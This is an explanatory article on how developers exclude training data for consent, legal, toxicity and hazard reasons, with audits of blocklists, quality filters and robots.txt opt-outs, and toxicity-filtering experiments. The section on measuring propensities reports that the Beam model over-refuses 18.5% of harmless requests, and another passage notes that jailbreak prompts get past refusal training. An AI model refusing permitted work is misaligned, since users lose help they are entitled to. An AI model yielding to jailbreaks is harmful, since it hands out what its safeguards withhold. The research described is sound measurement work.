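# How leaving out training data for consent, legal and safety reasons affects what AI models know, value and recognise

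## What is removed from training data, and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing, most of it copied from the public web. Its developers never use everything they collect. They leave out some pages because the owner objects, the law forbids their use, the content is abusive, or the content could help someone cause mass harm. Data exclusion means removing a category of material before training, for any reason. A model trained without that material may lack certain facts, behave differently, or fail to recognise such material. Researchers disagree about which of these effects occur, and when.

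### How a language model is made

Development starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it finds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives unusually full figures for what happens next. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. The English text in the remaining pages came to 100.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Deleting near-copies left 47.0 trillion, applying simple rules about the form of a document left 14.9 trillion, and filtering with a classifier for writing quality left 6.7 trillion. These steps removed about fourteen in every fifteen English tokens for duplication or poor quality alone.

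Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over the whole collection, the software tries to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

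An excluded document contributes nothing to training, but other documents on the same subject still do, so deleting one web page rarely removes a fact from what the model learns. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant. Many developers then add a shorter stage on a richer mix of text, known as midtraining or annealing. In post-training, the last stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward or penalise the answers it produces. This also teaches the model what to refuse.

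Most exclusion happens between the crawl and pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the removal of harmful content, copyright and privacy violations, and dangerous knowledge at this stage. Some exclusion happens earlier, when a crawler skips a site. Developers who want to remove a subject also have to filter the midtraining mix, because it tends to contain many scientific papers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques could serve censors, states that a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it.

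### Four reasons for leaving text out

Consent is the hardest of the four to illustrate from a developer's own account. The nearest example in Beam is computer code. Reflection ran licence detectors over its source files and deleted those with restrictive licences, in effect treating the licence as a record of whether the owner consented. Website owners can refuse consent through an opt-out, a machine-readable signal, usually in a robots.txt file, that asks AI crawlers not to take the site's content.

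Legal bans guided some of the data filtering for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking web domains that the EU or its member states have banned for spreading propaganda and disinformation. The bans restrict public access to the sites, and the developers extended them to training data. They found more pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining data, so they sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT, about 5% of Russian documents. Vocabulary is a poor way to distinguish propaganda from a sober history of the same war, so the filtering presumably removed some of both.

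Toxicity covers abuse, hate and, for most developers, pornography. Reflection filtered "not safe for work" text out of Beam's data, and Bergmanis and colleagues dropped domains with pornographic keywords.

Hazard means knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI reported filtering out dangerous biological knowledge in the 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research lab EleutherAI about its own filtering experiment, cites that card as an example of filtering for safety. More than a year later, Reflection still defers detection tailored to individual harms to its future models.

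Some of this removal is required by law. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right, and reservations for online material must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether such use is fair use. European privacy law requires a lawful basis for processing personal data and gives people rights to object and to have data erased. Reflection removes sensitive personal details from all its pretraining data, while Bergmanis and colleagues replace details such as phone and bank account numbers with invented ones. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so developers of image models in particular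 have to find and delete them.

### How little developers disclose

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models for what they say about filtering harmful content. It sorted the methods into eight types and found no mention of any method for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. The survey also shows that developers became more open about their filtering, then less so. The first generation of models had little or no harm filtering. After an influential 2021 critique by Bender and colleagues, some developers published their filters and results in full. More recent reports follow the documentation templates but disclose very little. The report for Google's Gemma, for example, names "heuristics and model-based classifiers" and gives little more detail.

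*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's blog post, reviewed the frontier developers that had mentioned filtering for harmful content. It found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how, and in what quantity, or of how they checked that the filtering had worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same criticism. Even Reflection's detailed report on Beam gives no quantity for safety filtering, although it gives quantities for quality filtering in trillions of tokens to three decimal places.

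EleutherAI attributes developers' secrecy about training data to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, a standard report card for datasets that would show the spread of safety scores across a sample and how often phrases from each category of harm appear per million tokens. Without something like it, outsiders who notice an odd gap in a commercial model can seldom tell whether missing data caused it. Most of the causal evidence therefore comes from researchers who train their own models, which can be expensive. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models were far smaller than Beam.

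### How the filters work

Two numbers describe how well any filter does its job:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{target documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{target documents removed}}{\text{all target documents}}$$

Low precision means that harmless text goes too. Low recall means that the model still sees what the developer wanted to hide.

A blocklist is a list of words or web addresses whose presence gets a document removed. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to biological weapons, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. Any document containing two or more of them was a candidate for removal. A random sample of the list includes "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", so an ordinary article about a vaccine could easily qualify. On a test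 set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision. When web documents were added to the test, recall held steady and precision fell to 44%.

Even 44% is probably too high an estimate for the open web, because over a third of the documents in that test were real targets, a far larger share than on the web. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In one version of the experiment, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 then reviewed the flagged documents and confirmed only 0.94% of the collection for removal. If the classifier was right, roughly eight of every nine documents that the blocklist alone would have deleted were harmless.

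Profanity filters can remove too little, because a list of bad words misses contempt expressed in polite language. *Safety Pretraining* notes that datasets still contain toxic text after their makers have filtered them by web address and bad words.

A classifier filter is a small model that scores each document, and the developer removes every document that scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled documents. A lower threshold catches more unwanted documents but also removes more harmless ones. Their two-stage filter removed 2.02% of the midtraining documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 4.96% at 0.0105. Long documents were more likely to be removed, because the team scored them in chunks and dropped the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead,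 since unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. According to *Position*, keyword and domain blocking is the easier way to remove a specific fact or historical event, while a trained classifier can remove an abstract concept or a viewpoint.

Computation is not much of an obstacle to filtering training data. The most computationally intensive of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering set-ups used 0.83% as much computation as training did.

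Source-level exclusion drops a whole website, code repository or publisher without anyone reading the individual documents. Its precision and recall depend on the purpose. If the purpose is to honour an opt-out, precision is perfect by definition because everything on the site is a target, but recall is imperfect because quotations, reposts and pirated copies appear on other sites. If the purpose is to remove propaganda, precision is lower because a domain ban also removes the site's weather reports and football results.

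Harm filters also wrongly remove a disproportionate amount of text about some minorities. Filters with no moral purpose, such as quality rules, can change a subject's coverage just as much. Reflection found that a standard set of quality rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science text it chose to keep.

### What researchers measure

Knowledge here means facts that a model can state. The standard test is a multiple-choice exam, but a model can score well on one without knowing the facts. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models that saw only the answer options, without the question, scored between 50% and 55%. The team therefore discarded the 405 questions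 that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options. Instead, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the most likely answer as its choice. Researchers use general exams on other subjects to check whether the filter damaged anything else.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the mismatch:

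$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers. This matters for exclusion because a score at chance level has two very different explanations. The model may spread its probability evenly over the options, or it may be sure of itself and wrong, and an accuracy figure looks the same in both cases.

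A model's propensities are its moral and behavioural tendencies, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. Researchers measure them by prompting the model many times and having people or another model grade the output. Reflection's graders sort Beam's replies into answers, refusals and pivots to something safer. By their count, Beam refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Its responses to the other 18.5% of harmless requests are over-refusals, which a test using only harmful requests would miss.

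Recognition of harm is a model's ability to tell that a text is abusive or an image is violent, which is separate from any tendency to produce such material. Researchers measure it by testing the model on labelled examples and counting how many it classifies correctly. They may also fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that runs on the model's internal activity, to check whether the model represents the distinction even when its answers do not show it.

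### Two opposed expectations

EleutherAI starts from the intuition that people cannot get dangerous knowledge from a model that never learned it. For example, a model that never learned how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusal.

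A competing idea is that a model cannot recognise, or reliably avoid, what it never saw. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this idea to Maini and colleagues, who wrote *Safety Pretraining*, and to Li and colleagues. Both groups found that, after safety training, filtered models were less robust to some attacks than unfiltered ones, and suggested that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

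The two ideas may be about different things. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that exclusion works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and fails on propensities such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. If they are right, whether exclusion works depends mainly on how concentrated the relevant text is, and toxicity is a bad candidate for removal because it is spread thinly over the whole web. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists the difference between types of harm as an open question, along with whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed every filter.

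### What else could explain a difference

A model trained on filtered data has less text to learn from, and may do worse for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens in total, repeating a little of the data for the filtered models to reach that number.

Filtering also changes the mix of topics. A filter for dangerous biology removes much ordinary biology too, so the model may fail a test because it is weak in science generally. In one set-up, the team kept the share of science in the midtraining data about level by filling the gaps with documents that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared. They also checked whether the filter had removed exam-like documents and left the model unused to multiple choice. Extra training on nearly 99,000 such documents raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each,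 so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

Results also depend on when the model is tested. Many studies test a model only after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on labelled insults, for instance, can teach a model to spot insults even if they were filtered out of its pretraining data. Testing the base model avoids this problem, but the results then describe a model that ordinary users never use.

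Post-training can hide an effect of exclusion or produce something that looks like one. During one stage of Beam's post-training, its score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. In the next stage, the refusal score fell by 4.4% and compliance rose by 9.9%. The pretraining data was the same throughout. Model size has a similar influence. In early trials, Reflection moved from a 100-billion-parameter model to a 501-billion-parameter one for its safety training, with the same data and recipe, and over-refusals fell by nearly half. Anyone who attributes a difference between two commercial assistants to their training data first has to rule out the effects of post-training and model size, usually without access to either base model.

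## Audits of what harm filters and website opt-outs remove

Researchers can learn a lot about data exclusion without training a model. They run a filter over a sample of the web and compare what it deletes with what it keeps, or they download thousands of robots.txt files and count the sites that disallow AI crawlers. These audits cost much less than a training run and use public data, so they are the easiest way to find out whose text is excluded.

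### The C4 blocklist

Google trained the language model T5 on C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a dataset of English web pages from an April 2019 crawl. One of the dataset's cleaning rules deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes plain words such as "sex".

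For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without its word blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (under 8%), but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist presumably removed a larger share of them.

The team sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. To see which groups lost most, the researchers searched for 22 patterns of identity terms and measured how strongly each went together with deletion:

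$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention}) \, P(\text{removal})}$$

The value is zero if the blocklist deletes pages with the term as often as other pages, and positive if it deletes them more often. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, above words for race and ethnicity. The team read a sample of only 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the sort of text the list's users wanted to remove.

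Dodge and colleagues also used a classifier built from 60 million tweets and US census data to guess which dialect of English each page was in. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were classified as African American English. The team recommended against using blocklists to clean web data.

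### Filters for quality and language

Quality and language filters also favour some people's writing over others'. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used those pages to identify what the owners did, what interested them and where they were. They then ran ten common filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on one other page from each site.

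For most of these filters, the researchers simulated deleting the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. If a filter took no account of occupation, every occupation would lose about 10% of its pages. One quality classifier, which scores pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, deleted 33% of the pages by home inspectors. It also put 37% of the pages by game developers in its top tenth. So its quality score partly measures subject matter. Pages from less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

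The language filters had trouble recognising English from Asia. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some pages mixed English with another language, and the filters misclassified others because they contained many product or place names. But pages by individuals did better than pages by organisations, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth. They tested each filter separately, but developers use several together, and the combined effect could be larger or smaller. They also cite an audit that found similar skews in a filter for image datasets.

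A developer who dropped every harm filter would therefore still end up with an uneven dataset. This applies to African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 open pretraining datasets, using the same tweet-based classifier as the C4 audit. It made up at most 0.18% of documents, and only 0.007% in RedPajama, a dataset modelled on the one behind Meta's Llama. A dataset of strictly educational pages had even less. In C4, the blocklist cut the number of African American Language documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. Dropping the verb "to be", as in "he at home", was their most common grammatical feature before the blocklist was applied and was far less prominent afterwards.

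Next, the team ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality over web text in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, so a developer using those filters would be more likely to delete these texts.

This result is weaker than it looks because the classifier often mislabelled texts as African American Language. In the team's own check, three native speakers read 1,054 texts from C4 that had been given this label. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts that the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those at 0.9 or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. For the filter test, Deas and colleagues chose texts with a probability of 0.8 or more, where the native speakers had found the fewest real examples. The filter test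 used a different dataset, so its error rate may differ. Still, some of the 13 filters were probably penalising junk pages, and the same doubt applies to the 42% figure from the C4 audit.

The team also scored transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics, all of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. Such natural speech is rare online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. The dialect text that remains in C4 is also an odd sample. The readers thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of it, and about 12% of the documents overlapped with hip hop lyrics.

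### Whose names disappear

Auditing filters by the names in a text avoids having to guess the text's dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, found that developers say little about filtering, and tested seven of the filters they had catalogued. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 web crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people whose gender and origin are known. The database was built from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of these people, and two-thirds of the mentions were of Western men. The study's "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

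The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed. The Shutterstock list is the C4 blocklist under another name. Hatebase is a list of slurs, the next three filters are toxicity classifiers, and the last two keep text that resembles a chosen source.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
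| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make vulnerable groups even more under-represented. The results support this for women, since a group of women has the highest removal rate under all five harm filters, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Under Perspective, the gap between Western women and Western men is about four mentions in a sample of 128,000. Even the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five, only lowers Western women's share of all mentions from 17.3% to 17.0%. There is no consistent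 pattern by origin, and the Shutterstock list removes post-colonial men least.

The harm filters in this test deleted single sentences, whereas the makers of C4 deleted whole pages, so the losses in a real dataset could be several times larger. However, some of the gender gap comes from removals that a developer would want. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. The test covers only people with a Wikidata entry, which excludes nearly everyone.

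The filters also flagged different kinds of text as harmful. The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list were sexual words, while those for Hatebase included "slave" and "blacks". Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. By choosing a filter, developers also choose which kinds of harm to remove, often without saying so.

The quality filters were useless as harm filters. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but left about 90% of those the harm filters had flagged, while deleting the same share at random would have left 85%. The OpenWebText-based filter removed 45% of sentences and left 69.3% of the flagged ones, while random deletion would have left 55%. Both filters therefore raised the proportion of flagged sentences in the remaining text.

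### Filters, guardrails and human readers

Many companies also use guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A group whose text is removed before training might be silenced again by these guardrails. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested for this by running four pretraining filters and three guardrails on the same web sentences. The guardrails were Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and MD-Judge from an academic group.

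They compared flag rates across groups within a set of 72,659 sentences:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% | 46.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| Dolma's FastText classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 29.0% |
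| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% | 6.5% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% | 37.9% |

The fourth filter, HateBERT, flagged almost nothing in any group. The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than mentions of the comparison groups. Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often, because its slurs target other groups.

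At least one filter had already flagged each of the 72,659 sentences. The 99.3% for Central America therefore means that nearly all the flagged sentences mentioning the region contained a word on the Shutterstock list, not that the list removes 99.3% of web text about Central America. The United Nations scheme that the team used counts Mexico as part of Central America, and figures this close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from pornographic pages sorted by nationality, although the team doesn't report checking this. If so, the filters may have flagged these sentences for their sexual content rather than for the people they mention. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, or how much more text about one group than another gets deleted overall.

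The team also checked what the filters let through. Of 257,210 further sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. About a third of the sentences Llama-Guard classified as unsafe concerned private information, and another third concerned intellectual property. None of the four filters checks for either, so developers who rely on them have no protection against such content. MD-Judge placed 2,948 of the unflagged sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation. This is a clearer failure, since three of the filters are meant to catch hateful or toxic text.

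Those 2,948 sentences may not all have been hateful, because human readers rejected most of the guardrails' verdicts. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so these figures overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary text. But if the readers are even partly right, the guardrails' count of missed hate speech is too high.

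The students didn't always agree with each other. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but most sentences were easy to keep, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The students scored 0.46. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed better than that, at 0.60, while Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two. The Shutterstock list had a kappa of about 0.5 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. A crude list of sexual words thus matched two modern guardrails about as well as the two students matched each other.

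The students' written reasons show why the task is hard. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as merchandise, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. The examples on both sides were advertisements, and it isn't obvious why the students treated them differently. They kept 54 political sentences for their viewpoint and marked 17 for removal as slanted. They kept another 76 sentences for their practical information, including a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged as toxic. The team acknowledges that two students at one research group can't settle what a dataset should contain, but their choices do show that reasonable readers want to keep much of what these systems would delete.

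### A worked example

To illustrate what a change in a group's share means, suppose a developer has 1,000,000 pages, of which 20,000 mention a minority group. Of those, 2,000 are hateful and 18,000 are harmless. A filter removes 1,600 of the hateful pages, 2,800 of the harmless ones, and 4% of the 980,000 pages that don't mention the group.

The filter has removed 4,400 of the group's 20,000 pages, or 22%, and 39,200 of the others. If *g* is the group's original share, *r_g* the removal rate for its pages and *r_o* the rate for all others, the new share is

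$$\frac{g(1-r_g)}{g(1-r_g) + (1-g)(1-r_o)} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.78}{0.02 \times 0.78 + 0.98 \times 0.96} \approx 1.63\%$$

The group's share fell from 2.0% to about 1.63%, and 64% of the removed pages that mentioned it were harmless. A harmless page that mentioned the group was almost four times as likely to be removed as a page that didn't mention it.

However, the filter also caught 80% of the hateful pages, cutting their share of all pages about the group from 10% to 2.6%. A model trained on the filtered data would read about the group less often, but a smaller share of what it read would be hateful. Even a perfect filter would have lowered the group's share of the data. If it had deleted all 2,000 hateful pages, no harmless pages about the group, and the same 4% of other pages, the group's share would have been 1.88%.

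A fall in a group's share of the data doesn't prove that a filter made mistakes. To find out whether it did, someone has to read the deleted pages and separate the hateful from the harmless, and most audits do this for no more than a few hundred texts.

### Which websites opt out

Because an opt-out takes out a whole website, its effect on a dataset depends on which owners use it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains from three large datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, between 2016 and April 2024. The team counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely barred at least one crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a non-profit whose free archive of the web is used to build many training datasets.

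The share of tokens in the three datasets that came from restricted sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The jump came straight after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners block them by name.

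Each developer faces only part of that loss. In the largest C4 sources, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, those holding 13.3% barred Anthropic, and those holding 4.1% barred Meta. Longpre and colleagues think site owners often leave out the smaller companies because they don't know about them or can't keep their lists up to date. Some sites bar crawler names that Anthropic says it doesn't own. Terms of service restrict more of the data, about 45% of C4's tokens, but most crawlers can't read them.

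The restrictions also came after the datasets were collected. C4's text dates from 2019, and if a newspaper blocks crawlers in 2024, developers still have the copies they already made. The opt-outs therefore affect recent writing first. The team expected crawls that respect robots.txt to contain older text over time, with less news and forum discussion and more text from shops and organisations.

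*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined how 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, treat 63 AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have the file, and across all working sites the figures were about 58% and 7%.

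The gap is recent. In September 2023, only 23% of reputable sites barred an AI crawler. Popularity explains at most part of the gap, because the two kinds of site behave similarly among the 10,000 or so most visited websites but differ among less visited ones.

A site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, whatever its robots.txt file says. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, nearly equal shares of reputable sites (24.8%) and misinformation sites (25.6%) refused them. Under Anthropic-AI, one of the names that Anthropic says it doesn't own, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2% respectively. Looking only at robots.txt files therefore overstates how open misinformation sites are to crawlers.

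Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues raise the possibility that AI models are absorbing more misinformation as newspapers opt out of crawling, but they make no claim about what models do, and they had no access to any company's training data. Their study shows only what crawlers may collect for free. Developers can then buy licences from newspapers and filter out known misinformation sites, as the makers of TildeOpen did with domains banned in the EU.

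### Who sets the signal

All of this treats an opt-out as the site owner's decision, as does European law. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked whether owners actually make that decision. In October 2026 he crawled 3,445,751 working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, using lists of domains from Common Crawl. He compared each site's robots.txt file with the templates that website platforms and hosting companies write for their customers.

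Opt-outs were rare, ranging from 0.70% of the German sites to 3.82% of the Czech ones. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, most came from one e-commerce platform, Shoptet. Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, a line refusing AI training appeared in the files of Shoptet's shops, apparently through a single software release. The platform opts shops out of training by default, though owners can change the setting. Without Shoptet's template, the opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84% in the Czech Republic and from 2.94% to 0.88% in Slovakia.

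Defaults strongly affected how many sites opted out. Where a platform switched the opt-out on, it appeared on 60–95% of the platform's sites. Where owners had to switch it on themselves, as with the hosting company Squarespace and the network provider Cloudflare, it appeared on at most 2.1%. Across the five countries, platform and hosting defaults accounted for 15–78% of all opt-outs. Lawenda calls this delegated consent. Most of the shopkeepers might have opted out themselves, but nobody has asked them.

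Thousands of small Czech and Slovak shops now opt out because of a software update, whereas large publishers mostly seem to opt out on purpose. This complicates the prediction that shops would fill the space left by newspapers. It is unclear how much a model loses when these shops opt out, since *AboutMe* found that common quality filters already remove a lot of text from online stores. For languages with relatively little text online, though, a single company's default could matter more than it would for English.

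Lawenda also found that other audits undercount opt-outs when they use lists of sites made from Common Crawl's data, because sites that block its crawler rarely get onto those lists. To measure the error, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak registry. There, 4.30% of working sites opted out, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, which means the list had missed about a third of opt-outs. Lists of popular sites overstate opt-outs, because popular sites were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest.

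### From missing text to a changed model

None of these researchers trained a model with and without the missing text. Dodge and colleagues came closest to linking data to behaviour. They asked UnifiedQA, a version of T5, 294,000 questions that each required a choice between people of two ethnicities. The model tended to attach good qualities to "Jewish" and bad ones to "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The match is suggestive, but the team says it hasn't shown that one caused the other, and the comparison concerns text that stayed in C4. The team also says that models will do badly on text by and about minorities as "a direct consequence" of the blocklist, but didn't test this.

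The prediction may well be right, but it doesn't necessarily follow. A model might learn as much from 15,600 pages about a group as from 20,000, particularly if many of the pages repeat each other. But a dialect that makes up 0.07% of a dataset has so little text that losing a third of it could matter far more than the same loss would for mainstream English. An audit can't show how much text can be removed before a model learns less. Some developers have now trained models only on text they had permission to use, which directly tests the effect of opt-outs. Researchers can test harm filters by training the same model twice, once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data, and comparing the results.

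## Experiments that remove toxic text

Most experiments with toxicity filters measure toxic output with a test from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). The test has 100,000 sentence openings from the web, some of them toxic, for a model to continue. The Perspective API, an automated scorer trained on comments from online forums, rates each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that all five models it tested could produce text scoring above 0.5 within 100 attempts, even with no opening to continue. The researchers suspected that the models had learned this from their pretraining data.

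### The 2021 experiments

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. The filters removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The team generated 25 continuations of each prompt and checked whether any scored above 0.5. With non-toxic prompts, at least one did 44% of the time for the model trained on ordinary C4 and 17% of the time for the model trained on the most heavily filtered version. With toxic prompts, the figures were 87% and 41%.

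Filtering the output worked better. The team had the model trained on ordinary C4 write up to four continuations, then used a separate classifier to pick one with a low toxicity score. The figures fell to 5% for non-toxic openings and 31% for toxic ones.

The filtered models were also worse at predicting text. Researchers often express this as perplexity, which comes from the average loss over *T* tokens:

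$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The heaviest filter raised perplexity from about 10.0 to 11.8 on the least toxic documents and from 13.7 to 33.8 on the most toxic. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The team trained every version for the same number of steps and saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets, so a shortage of text probably isn't the main cause of the higher perplexity.

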